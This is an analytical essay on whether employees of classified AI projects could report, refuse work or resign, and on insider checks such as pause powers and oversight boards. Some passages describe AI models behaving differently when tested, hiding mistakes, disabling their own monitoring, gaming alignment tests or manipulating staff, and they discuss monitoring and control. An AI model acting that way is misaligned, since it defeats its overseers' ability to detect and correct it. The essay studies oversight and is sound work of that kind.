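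### Inspectors general since January 2025

On January 24, 2025, Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Pentagon. The Pentagon inspector general's office receives reprisal complaints under section 4701 and urgent concerns from NSA contractors, so it would be the main outside channel for employees on much of the classified work labs now do.

The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. Eight dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the president had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them, reasoning that he could give notice and remove them again. Days later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officers that he would overhaul a complaint system he called "weaponized" and promised to end anonymous complaints.

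Nobody has measured how the dismissals of inspectors general have changed reporting. Their offices still exist, career investigators still take complaints, and the legal deadlines still apply. The larger effect is probably on complaints that would embarrass the administration. An inspector general who knows that the president can unlawfully dismiss a predecessor, and that a court will leave the dismissal in place, has reason to be cautious. A lab employee reporting a contractor's fraud has less cause to worry than one reporting that the Pentagon misused a model.

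### The case for using the channels

An inspector general can collect evidence from more than one compartment, which neither a journalist nor a colleague can do. In the divided safety team example, an inspector general could interview the researchers in both compartments, who cannot lawfully compare notes. If the model is hiding its mistakes, their accounts could lead to a correction without showing a foreign government how to exploit the fault.

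Amendments to the law passed in December 2024 allow a person to give an intelligence agency's inspector general classified information that the person was not cleared to have, if they follow the security procedures. An uncleared engineer who came across a secret test result could therefore report it without breaking a nondisclosure agreement. The engineer would still have to store and transmit it properly, so the law would not excuse taking a copy home.

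Advocates have steadily improved these protections. The Government Accountability Project's *National Security* (2025) says the group helped win statutory protection for hundreds of thousands of intelligence contractors who had none. The group represents whistleblowers and takes credit for the reforms, so it is not neutral. But Congress did extend the law to contractors' employees in 2018 and broaden it in 2022 and 2024. The 2019 complaint about Ukraine also reached Congress despite the Justice Department's advice, and the House impeached the president.

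Inspectors general would still need people who can understand the evidence, and Wilson and colleagues describe a shortage of qualified technical staff in government agencies. Deciding whether a model deliberately hid its mistakes or just made them is much harder than checking whether a contractor billed twice for the same work. An inspector general would have only 14 days to judge whether such an allegation is credible.

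### Challenging the classification itself

An employee who thinks officials have wrongly classified a test result can ask the government to reconsider. Executive Order 13526 forbids classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. The Steady State's *An Open Letter to Current Federal National Security Employees Regarding Classification* (2026) reminds federal staff that, under the order, people with authorized access are also "encouraged and expected" to challenge classification they believe is improper. The Steady State, a group of more than 420 former national security officials, calls this a duty. But the order sets no penalty for staying silent, so for most employees the duty works more like a right.

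Agencies must offer employees who challenge a classification decision a review by an impartial official or panel, and must protect them from retribution. An agency normally has 60 days to respond. If it has not answered within 120 days, the employee can take the challenge to an interagency appeals panel. The information stays classified while the challenge is pending.

A classification challenge may be useful to a lab researcher because she would not have to prove danger or lawbreaking. She could argue that a general finding, such as "the model behaves differently when it detects a test", reveals nothing about military operations. Officials might agree to treat that finding as unclassified and keep the test data secret, but the contract or the lab's confidentiality agreement could still stop her from publishing it.

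The rule against classifying information to hide wrongdoing is hard to use because it depends on why officials classified something, which an employee can rarely prove. A document may also contain both evidence of misconduct and a real military secret, so an official could classify it to protect the secret while being glad that this also hides the misconduct. In either case, the employee can report the misconduct to an inspector general without first proving that the document was improperly classified.

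### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It had not become law by mid-October 2026, when the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for it. Sayidali and her co-authors want Congress to expand the current proposals before passing them.

As introduced, the bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first term covers security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. The second covers breaches of federal law and any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill would therefore protect some warnings about lawful conduct, and unlike California's SB 53, it sets no threshold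 of deaths or financial damage. But the requirement that a danger be "specific" could exclude the same speculative warnings that the contractor laws exclude.

Employees could report to a regulator, the attorney general, law enforcement, any member of Congress or a responsible person at the company. They would take retaliation claims to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The option to go to court matters because the department can be slow. According to Wilson and colleagues, it took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower. Employees who won could get their jobs back with double back pay, and companies could not use employment contracts to waive these rights or force disputes into arbitration.

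The bill does not exclude classified projects or intelligence contractors, so it could let an employee on an NSA contract sue in court, which section 3234 does not. But it protects only "lawful" reporting, and giving classified details to an unauthorized official is not lawful, so the employee would still need a cleared recipient. In court, the government could claim that the evidence was a state secret and ask the judge to exclude it, which might end the case. Wilson and colleagues, who support the bill, accept that whistleblower laws may need exceptions for national security, so Congress could narrow the bill further.

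The bill also regulates employers, but a lab does not decide who keeps a clearance. A lab that fired a cleared researcher for reporting a dangerous model would have to defend itself before the Labor Department. If the contracting agency revoked her clearance instead, her case would again fall under the agency's own appeal process and *Egan*.

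## Would refusing tasks or resigning still have force?

An employee whose complaint fails can still refuse to do the work. A project needs people who know how to build its models, and they can resign without an inspector general's approval. The effect depends on how hard they are to replace and on who learns why they left.

### The right to quit

A civilian on a secret project may quit. The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labor as well as slavery, and in 1911 the Supreme Court relied on it to strike down an Alabama law that in effect punished workers for leaving after taking an advance on their wages. An employer can sue a departing researcher for money, but a court will not order her back to work. Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan to reduce researchers' freedom to leave would therefore have to rely on long notice periods or on pay that staff forfeit by leaving.

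Soldiers have no right to resign. During the Second World War, the staff of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, included more than a thousand scientists and technicians enlisted in the Army, who would have been deserters if they had walked out. Civilians could leave, but young men who did risked losing their exemption from the draft.

A cleared employee who resigns over classified test results cannot take them with her. On her last day, she loses her access and returns every classified document. A security officer reminds her of her obligations and asks her to sign a statement acknowledging them. Her duty not to disclose classified information lasts for life.

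An employee who refuses a task but stays in the job keeps her access for as long as managers think she needs it. She can keep watching the work and can point an inspector general to particular files instead of relying on memory. But managers can respond by reassigning her, which ends her need to know.

### What a project loses when someone leaves

A resignation can deprive a project of the person's skill. It can also show outsiders that someone who knew the work thought it was wrong. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic had force for the second reason, since the senators who took up his cause were responding to his letter, not to any delay in the company's research.

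Secrecy weakens a resignation's effect as a signal much more than it reduces the project's loss of skill. Prepublication review and the secrecy agreement limit what a former employee can publish, and colleagues in other compartments may never hear why the person left. But a project whose best engineer resigns still loses her skills, whether or not anyone outside knows.

Secrecy can even make an employee who resigns harder to replace. Suppose two of the six cleared engineers on a project quit. If the lab has no spare cleared staff, replacements from its commercial side would have to be vetted first. The project would have only four engineers for about eight months, unless the government could find suitable people who already held clearances. Many defense contractors' employees hold clearances, but few of them have trained a frontier model.

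An engineer in that position has some bargaining power before she leaves. A manager who expects an eight-month gap has good reason to change a test plan or drop a task to keep her. Outsiders would never learn of such a bargain, so it is hard to say how often people have made one.

### The Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, came to Los Alamos in early 1944 with a group of scientists from Britain. He had joined the work because he feared Hitler would get the bomb first. That March he heard an American general say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, a remark The Independent also reported. Late in the year he learned that Germany had given up its bomb program, and he asked to leave.

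Security officers produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of being a spy. They let him leave on condition that he did not tell his fellow scientists why he was leaving, according to *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of Pugwash, the disarmament movement he later helped to found. The stated reason was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He left on Christmas Eve, and some of his belongings disappeared on the train.

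Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project had almost no effect on the bomb. He was one physicist among thousands of staff, and officials kept him from telling others why he left. He was also the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

Events in 1945 suggest that others would not have followed Rotblat even if he had been free to talk. Everyone at Los Alamos knew in May that Germany had surrendered, and they kept working. In a 1985 article, Rotblat wrote that many colleagues stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some because they wanted to end the war with Japan first, and a few because they feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use it.

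Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory protested without leaving. James Franck, a Nobel laureate, had joined on the understanding that he could put his views on the bomb's use to someone at the top. In June 1945 he and six colleagues wrote a report predicting that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race. They urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first. Franck took the report to Washington but could not see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and had to leave it with Stimson's office. Within days four senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, advised the government that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war.

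Leo Szilard, who had signed the Franck Report, then drafted a petition to President Truman. The final version, dated July 17, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the surrender terms in detail and still refused, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility. Seventy people in Chicago signed it. Scientists at Oak Ridge, the project's uranium site in Tennessee, signed their own petitions. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer discouraged the physicist Edward Teller from circulating Szilard's petition.

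The petition went up the chain of command its signatories were trying to bypass. Szilard gave it to Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago work, and Compton passed it to the Army on July 24. General Leslie Groves, the project's commander, held it until August 1 before sending it to Stimson's office. The order to bomb had gone out a week earlier, and Truman, who was still abroad, probably never saw the petition.

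Prompt delivery of the petition might not have changed his mind. Compton had also polled 150 of the Chicago scientists, and the most popular option, with 46 percent, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. That wording was vague enough to include an attack on a city. But because the petition's signatories had followed the security rules, an officer they disagreed with controlled when it was delivered.

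After Hiroshima, Szilard asked permission to publish his petition, which described no weapon design. The Army marked it secret and warned him that he could lose his job and face prosecution if he released it. The definition of "secret" at the time covered harm to the government's prestige, which would not be a valid reason to classify something today. The petition stayed out of public view for more than a decade.

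The scientists had more success once the bomb was public knowledge. Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash* describes how many of them organized after the appeals by Franck and Szilard had failed. Their groups merged into what is now the Federation of American Scientists. They campaigned unsuccessfully for international control of nuclear energy, but they helped persuade Congress in 1946 to put the American program under a civilian commission. Lawmakers could now question them about the bomb, which had been impossible a year earlier.

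### The hydrogen bomb and missile defense

Hans Bethe had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, so his skill was far scarcer than Rotblat's. In 1949 he turned down Teller's invitation to work on the hydrogen bomb, and the following spring he criticized the weapon in Scientific American. The Atomic Energy Commission made the magazine cut parts of the article and destroy 3,000 printed copies. After the Korean War began, Bethe changed his mind and helped with the bomb, partly because he thought others would build it if he did not. If one of the best physicists in the world thought he was replaceable, an ordinary engineer will find it hard to feel irreplaceable.

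In the early 1980s Roy Woodruff ran the weapons programs at Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California. He had more inside knowledge than almost anyone of its X-ray laser, a device powered by a nuclear explosion that was supposed to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Edward Teller, who had helped to found the laboratory, told senior officials in Washington that the laser was much closer to working than Woodruff believed. Woodruff twice drafted letters correcting him, but the laboratory's director would not let him send them.

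In October 1985 Woodruff resigned his post but stayed at Livermore. Managers moved him to a small office that colleagues nicknamed Gorky West, after the city where the Soviet Union had confined the dissident Andrei Sakharov. Almost nobody outside the laboratory knew why he had stepped down. Two years later documents from his grievance reached the press, and members of Congress asked GAO to investigate. The University of California, which ran the laboratory, upheld his complaint about his treatment. The X-ray laser never worked as promised, and the government eventually dropped it.

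This is the clearest case of secrecy weakening a resignation. Woodruff was right about the physics and senior enough to be believed, and the people he needed to reach had clearances. Classification still helped his superiors, because no outside physicist could examine the test data and support him. For two years, officials in Washington kept funding the laser with little idea that the man in charge of it had quit over the claims made about it.

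David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned the same year from a panel advising the Pentagon on computing for President Reagan's missile-defense program, which included the X-ray laser. Newspapers reported his resignation within two weeks. His letter came with eight short essays arguing that nobody could ever trust the system's software. Its programmers could not know in advance what the targets and decoys would look like. Nobody could test it realistically short of a nuclear war, and an attack would be over before anyone could fix an error.

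The panel and the missile-defense program continued without Parnas. But he had started a public argument that other computer scientists could join, because his case rested on what they already knew about large software systems. By 1986, about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had pledged to refuse money from the program. Many of them had never worked for it, so the Pentagon lost few of the people already working on it.

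A cleared AI researcher could follow Parnas's example more easily than Woodruff's. She could argue from published research that no existing test can rule out that a model behaves well only when its inputs suggest it is being observed. Officials might insist on reviewing her text before publication, but they would have little to remove because the research is already public.

### Surveillance

When a researcher resigns, the lab keeps the code and the trained model. The NSA may have kept useful work in the same way when William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Ed Loomis, three veteran employees, retired in October 2001. They had built ThinThread, a system for sifting intercepted messages, but the agency had chosen a much more expensive one, Trailblazer. Binney also objected to the agency's new surveillance of Americans without warrants. He has said that the agency reused part of ThinThread for that surveillance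 and left out the privacy protections.

In 2002 the three and Diane Roark, a congressional staff member, complained about waste to the Pentagon's inspector general. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, gave the investigators evidence from inside the agency. The investigators' report largely supported the complaint, but most of it stayed classified. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006 after spending more than $1 billion.

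The following year, FBI agents looking for the source of a newspaper story about the surveillance searched the homes of all five. Prosecutors charged only one of them, Drake, who had been in touch with a reporter. They charged him under the Espionage Act, then dropped the felony charges in 2011 when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor. The group's complaints through official channels led to a finding of waste but had no publicly visible effect on surveillance.

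Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered NSA computer systems in Hawaii, had read about Drake. In 2013 he left the country and gave journalists many classified documents. The first story revealed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that the law had not authorized this, and Congress ended the bulk collection. Snowden has lived in Russia since 2013 and faces Espionage Act charges. A House committee concluded that he did great damage and that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with Americans' privacy.

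Snowden changed the law by leaking documents, not by resigning; the loss of his technical skill mattered little to the NSA. He could take the documents because his access as an administrator extended across compartments. In response, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said in August 2013 that the agency planned to cut its system administrators by about 90 percent and automate their work.

Mark Klein, an AT&T technician in San Francisco, had neither a clearance nor a secrecy agreement with the government. His job included maintaining fiber-optic cables, and he found that a device was copying the internet traffic on them and sending the copy to a locked room that only NSA-cleared staff could enter. He retired in 2004. In early 2006, after The New York Times had revealed the NSA's warrantless surveillance, he took company documents to the digital rights group EFF, which used them in a lawsuit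 against AT&T. Congress then gave the phone companies retroactive immunity, and the case failed.

The government never prosecuted Klein. His evidence was about wiring that his employer owned and anyone doing his job could see. Classified AI projects will have people like him working around them, such as an electrician who notices how much power a building draws, or an engineer on the commercial side who sees a model copied to a network he cannot enter. They can establish that something is happening, but the engineer could not say what the government does with the model, just as Klein could not say what the NSA did with the traffic.

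### Cases nobody heard of

Historians can study these people because their stories became public. An engineer who left a secret project over a moral objection and kept her promise of silence would appear in the records, if at all, as someone who changed jobs. The same is true of an engineer who quit over a danger that turned out to be imaginary. Famous cases therefore make resignation look more dramatic, and perhaps more justified, than it usually is.

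The bias also runs the other way, because successful protests can stay secret. If a manager on a secret program dropped a plan because two key people threatened to resign, both the plan and the threat may still be classified. The public cases are mostly ones in which private objections had already failed, so although they are good evidence of how secrecy can suppress a protest, they don't reliably show how often protests succeed.

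### Would a coerced lab fall behind?

The best argument that employees have power today is that their skills would be lost if they refused to work or resigned, even if the public knew nothing about it. jhallard, a former member of a frontier lab's technical staff, makes this argument in the essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* jhallard assumes that a determined government can rewrite the law and take over a lab, and asks what the government would then own.

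The essay starts from the fact that nobody has a reliable recipe for a frontier model. Labs depend on a small number of researchers who have learned by experience which experiments to trust, and the government cannot seize what they know. Many are already rich, and many chose their employer for its mission. California does not enforce agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor, so researchers can change labs whenever they like. Meta hired top researchers from its rivals at enormous salaries but had still not caught up when the essay appeared. A lab's success seems to depend on which people work together as well as how good each of them is.

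The essay then describes a scenario in which the government forces Anthropic to remove a model's refusals. The staff comply, but they stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves, so the job takes twice as long. Three or four senior people leave within a month, probably alignment researchers first. Managers spend their time reorganizing. Investors worry about political risk and the company can no longer pay for the computing power it has ordered, so the government bails it out and demands more classified work in return. Clearance rules then divide the staff. In the end, the government controls a lab that has fallen behind its competitors.

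jhallard calls this invented story a thought experiment. The early steps are the most believable, because an engineer who has lost faith in a project can work more slowly, or go home at six, without courage or coordination. The later steps are less believable. Google signed its classified contract in April 2026 against the wishes of hundreds of employees, and only a handful are known to have left over it. The government did punish Anthropic that spring, but for refusing, which probably gave its staff more reason to stay.

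The argument also depends on researchers having somewhere better to go. A researcher who leaves one lab for another strengthens a rival, and managers fear that more than the vacancy. If every leading American lab came under the same secrecy, a researcher who resigned could only move to another secret project, change fields or go abroad. She could not lawfully take classified knowledge to a commercial rival, and after several years of secret work she would have few publications to show a new employer. She would have the most power under partial secrecy, since commercial labs would still be hiring.

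### Why managers might risk a walkout

Money keeps many employees from resigning. A researcher who is already rich can afford to forfeit her shares, but most staff can't. Private contractors can pay far more than the civil service, so a classified project run through a lab, such as Aschenbrenner's proposed joint venture, need not lose people over salary.

Belief in the work may matter more than pay. Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed because they thought the war justified the bomb or because they wanted to finish the physics. A secret AI project that its leaders presented as a race against China would attract people with similar motives, and most people with doubts would never apply. After a year or two, the project might have few people left who were likely to resign in protest.

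Resignations would also do little damage to the government when rival suppliers can take over the work, as Palantir did for Project Maven. A lab that lost its best people over a military project would suffer, but officials could move the project to another lab within months, as they did with Anthropic's classified work.

The work also requires few people. Adapting an existing model for a military command takes far fewer engineers than training it did, and a lab with thousands of employees can probably find a few dozen who are willing. The other employees' objections don't affect that project unless they are ready to stop working on the general model. But a small team is easily disrupted. If three of twelve cleared engineers leave, the project loses a quarter of its staff and waits most of a year for replacements. Employees on such a team could have real leverage, provided they agree with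 each other and the government has no second team.

### AI does more of the research

jhallard admits that all of this may be temporary. If labs automate most of their research, a company that once depended on 200 irreplaceable people might depend on 15 executives, and governments have long experience of managing executives. A patient government could wait until the staff no longer mattered, and then take control without any of the damage.

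OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on this, estimating how often the company's AI agents finish research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

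AI agents already make refusing small tasks less effective. In 2018, if an engineer declined a half-day job, her manager had to ask a colleague, who might wonder why she had refused and decline too. In 2026, the manager can give the job to an agent, which will finish it about half the time, and nobody else needs to know that she refused.

The numbers are much weaker evidence of who could resign without harming a lab. They cover tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and the mix of tasks changed during the year, so people may have learned to delegate the easier ones. The survey answer is hypothetical and doesn't specify which 40 percent would go. OpenAI reported in September that agents were doing 3.1 workdays of labor, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures the work handed over, not the number of researchers it could replace. The figure had reached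 5.7 workdays per researcher per day by October, but it still counts the time agents spend running, even when they produce nothing useful.

Researchers still supply most of the judgment. The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' taste in research and said people had come up with the ideas sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra. But they also said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that people would stay ahead of the agents in coming up with ideas.

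Google reported less change. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in October. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. On that evidence, DeepMind would struggle to replace a large group of engineers at once. A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His interview remark is weaker evidence than a measurement, but it is more recent, and this field changes within weeks.

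The evaluator METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI research at Anthropic had sped up, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its earlier rate. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration, and the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other labs' models.

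A rough calculation of the effect of a walkout can treat progress as proportional to the number of researchers, though this ignores how much some of them matter. A lab that AI had sped up to 1.9 times its old pace could then lose 47 percent of its researchers and still advance as fast as it used to. At 1.4 times, it could lose 29 percent. A company in that position would still fall behind competitors that had sped up as much and lost nobody. But a government with a single central project and no domestic rival might settle for the old pace. So AI assistance reduces employees' power most in a consolidated project, where they would already have the fewest other places to work.

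Outsiders can't easily improve on this calculation. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. A classified project would publish even less. Its own staff might not know how replaceable they were until some of them left.

Automation also changes who can notice a problem. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 percent of the checks they made on training runs but failed on 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. A lab would therefore automate the monitoring of training runs before the hardest engineering. The engineers would keep some power to delay a project by resigning. But a person who monitors a training run may be the first to see a model doing something it should not, and on a secret project, where few people are allowed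 to see the results, she may be the only one.

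## Could a classified AI project be built to keep insider checks?

A government AI project would have some checks that a private lab lacks. Civil servants and military officers swear an oath to support and defend the Constitution. Federal law bars most agencies, but not the main intelligence agencies, from punishing civil servants for refusing an order that would require them to break the law. An inspector general could demand the project's records, and Congress could question its leaders in closed session or cut off its funding. At a private lab, an employee's last resort inside the company is usually the board, which may have chosen the chief executive she is complaining about.

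State control could also remove a commercial reason to ignore warnings. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that competition undermines the labs' safety frameworks, and notes that Anthropic's framework allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival got ahead. A single project could set one threshold for pausing, and no domestic competitor would profit from the pause. A researcher's request for another month of tests would not delay a product launch.

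Much of this depends on who runs the project. Engineers who work for a contractor normally take no oath. Competition with China could replace competition between companies, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that fear of falling behind could lead the project to accept some risk of catastrophe. Inspectors general have less job security than the law suggests, since the president unlawfully dismissed many of them in January 2025. State control would therefore help most against a careless contractor and least against misuse by the president's own appointees. A project shared with allies, as Belfield proposes, would add governments that the president cannot dismiss, but it would give more people access to its secrets.

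### Fewer people, fewer witnesses

Leaders who want to seize power illegally have always needed help from soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse or tell someone. Forethought, a research group, argued in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that advanced AI could do much of their work, so a handful of people might be able to seize power without them. Secrecy adds to the danger because fewer people know what the leaders are doing, and those who do know risk prison for revealing it.

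In a simple model, the chance that an illegal plan is exposed rises with the number of people who know about it. If *n* people know and each has the same independent chance *p* of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance that any one person exposes the plan | Chance of exposure if 200 people know | Chance of exposure if 10 people know |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 98 percent | 18 percent |
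| 0.5 percent | 63 percent | 5 percent |

In a hypothetical example, cutting the group from 200 people to 10 lowers the chance of exposure from 98 to 18 percent, even if everyone is as willing to speak as before. If vetting and the threat of prison also make each person a quarter as likely to speak, the chance falls to 5 percent. The example leaves out how people influence one another. One disclosure can encourage others, and a respected colleague's silence can keep a whole team quiet.

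Stix and colleagues raise a similar worry about the labs' internal use of their own models. They describe a company whose AI speeds up its research until it gains great power without outsiders noticing, which could disrupt democratic institutions. They say many of these concerns would remain if the labs merged with a government project. Part of their remedy is to share information about internal models with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. If those agencies were running the project, they would be overseeing themselves, so Congress or some other independent body would have to receive the information too.

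Hastings-Woodhouse gives the most detailed safeguards for a central project, but her paper sets aside the concentration of power. She would also limit the project's oversight board, as far as possible, to questions of technical safety. The board could stop a model that might escape control, but it would have much less authority over one that works perfectly and helps officials spy on their political opponents.

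A private lab can also concentrate power in a few hands, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, and its executives answer to fewer people than a president does. But a government already commands soldiers and police, so a project that gave it the best AI as well would need stronger insider checks than a company does.

### Checks that give nobody new access

Anyone who learns a secret becomes a possible target for foreign spies, so officials have good reason to resist project designs that give more people access. Some useful checks avoid this problem because they rely on people who already know the secrets or involve information that never needed to be secret.

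Officials could classify a model's weights and the most important training methods, but leave safety findings and rules of use unclassified. They would write this into the project's classification guide, which tells staff which facts are secret. Staff could then say publicly that a model had disabled its own monitoring in 14 of 200 tests, while the test code and the model stayed secret. A researcher who resigned over that result could give it as her reason. The public could also read the rules of use, such as whether a person must approve each target. The Pentagon already publishes its general policy on autonomous weapons.

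Another reason to keep findings open is that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to seize control, as Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Good scores on the labs' alignment tests may only mean that the models learned in training to game them. She argues that standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on judgments they cannot examine. If a small cleared team chose a bad test, outsiders who could point out the flaw might never see the test.

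Publishing findings creates a security risk even though it gives nobody access to the model. A description of a fault can help an enemy exploit it, and detailed scores reveal how capable the model is. The project could hold back a finding for, say, 90 days while engineers fixed the fault, as software companies often do with security flaws. The larger risk is that officials would classify anything awkward. They can even classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something secret. Recent practice points toward secrecy. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the government's new process for advanced AI remained confidential.

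As another check, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that any member of a technical team, however junior, should be able to stop a training run at once. The employee would call a designated senior colleague, who would pause the run without asking anyone else. While on duty, that colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might have to justify the pause in writing within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. Similarly, anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it.

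A short pause would barely delay a training run. A 90-day run lasts 2,160 hours, so a one-hour halt would take up less than 0.05 percent of it, and twenty would take up less than 1 percent, provided the run restarted cleanly. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a saboteur could abuse the power to pause, but one person could not prolong a pause without senior approval. She also offers a weaker version in which staff ask auditors for a pause and the auditors decide quickly. This would protect better against sabotage but be slower in an emergency.

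Giving staff the power to halt a deployment would be harder. If soldiers are relying on a model during an operation, switching it off could put them in danger, and commanders would be unlikely to let an engineer do that alone. They might accept a rule that lets safety staff force a return to the previous version. Even then, employees might not use the power if they feared losing their clearances, and they could not halt a copy they didn't know about. Leaders planning something illegal would probably run a hidden copy, so auditors would need a tamper-resistant record of every copy running on the project's computers.

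Fixed declassification dates would be a slower check. Under Obama's order, an official who classifies information must set a date or event for its release, usually within ten years and, in most cases, no more than 25. Frontier models become outdated far sooner, so ten years of secrecy can shield officials from criticism long after the technology has stopped needing protection. Congress could require the project to release safety findings after two years and records of how officials used the models after four, unless an independent panel approved a delay. Weights and training methods could stay secret for longer.

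This would give nobody early access, though it could still help countries that were several years behind. It would fail if the panel approved every delay or if officials destroyed the records, and it could not stop a dangerous deployment next month. It would mainly be a deterrent, because officials who expect to answer for a decision while they are still in public life have more reason to listen to objections. By the time the public could read Leo Szilard's petition against bombing Japan without warning, Truman and most of the officials responsible had left office.

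### Checks that let a few more people in

An employee may need someone outside the project's management to judge a technical dispute. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes adapting a Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure in which a three-person panel reviews an employee's professional disagreement. Ideally the panelists know the subject and are outside the employee's chain of command, and the employee can appeal their decision. She would add a surrogate who presents the case so that the employee can stay anonymous. The project's internal auditors could serve on the panel, which would limit the number of new people involved. But if only two researchers know a test result, a surrogate can do little to hide which of them complained.

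Safety staff could also have a protected route to Congress. Under present law, employees must first fit their concern into a legal category. It might be better for the head of safety and one randomly chosen researcher to brief the intelligence committees every three months, with no managers present. Regular briefings would attract less suspicion than a complaint, and the researcher could answer questions without having to accuse anyone first. Committee members and their cleared staff already handle secrets in approved rooms, and they could discuss a model's faults without learning how engineers trained it.

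This route could fail in several ways. Presidents claim the power to decide who sees classified information, and the law lets them limit notice of some covert operations to eight congressional leaders. Members of Congress may not understand the evidence, and normally cannot repeat it in public. If they decide they must disclose it, they have more protection than an employee. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing, and the following year the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected him from prosecution for what he did there.

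A board with veto power would give safety staff more influence than a briefing would. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a civilian board of technical experts, modeled partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints the nuclear board's five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. The nuclear board can only make recommendations, but her board could forbid a training run or an internal deployment. Technical teams would have to present evidence that the next step was safe, and a supermajority would have to agree. An employee who thought the evidence was too weak could decline to support the safety case and explain why to the board, without having to prove that a disaster was coming.

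The board would add only a few people to the access list, but finding them could be difficult. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that many AI experts are unfamiliar with basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and that the project might have hired most of the labs' staff. A president could also appoint loyalists. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adding a special inspector general with the technical skill to audit the project, like the one Congress created for reconstruction in Afghanistan. The Pentagon's inspector general offers a model for public reporting, because its twice-yearly reports to Congress become public within 60 days, without the material that could harm national security.

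Using several cleared teams instead of one would widen access most. Two teams with separate managers could test the same model, so that neither manager could hide a bad result. The United States has long kept two laboratories that design nuclear weapons, Los Alamos and Livermore, partly so that scientists at each can check the other's work. Yet this did not stop Edward Teller from overselling Livermore's X-ray laser to officials in Washington. A second team may want the same budget and the same sponsor's approval as the first, and vetting may have selected its members in the same way. The second team could limit the security risk by querying the model through a controlled connection, without receiving a copy of the weights or details of the training.

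Some useful work needs very little secret information. Hastings-Woodhouse would have researchers outside the core project, with less demanding clearances, develop ways to check compliance with AI treaties. They would keep more freedom to publish and work with foreign colleagues, but would not see what was happening inside the core project.

### Outside evaluators inside the labs

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Evaluators had often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how staff monitor a model and respond when it misbehaves, and an outsider can hardly judge this from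 the model alone.

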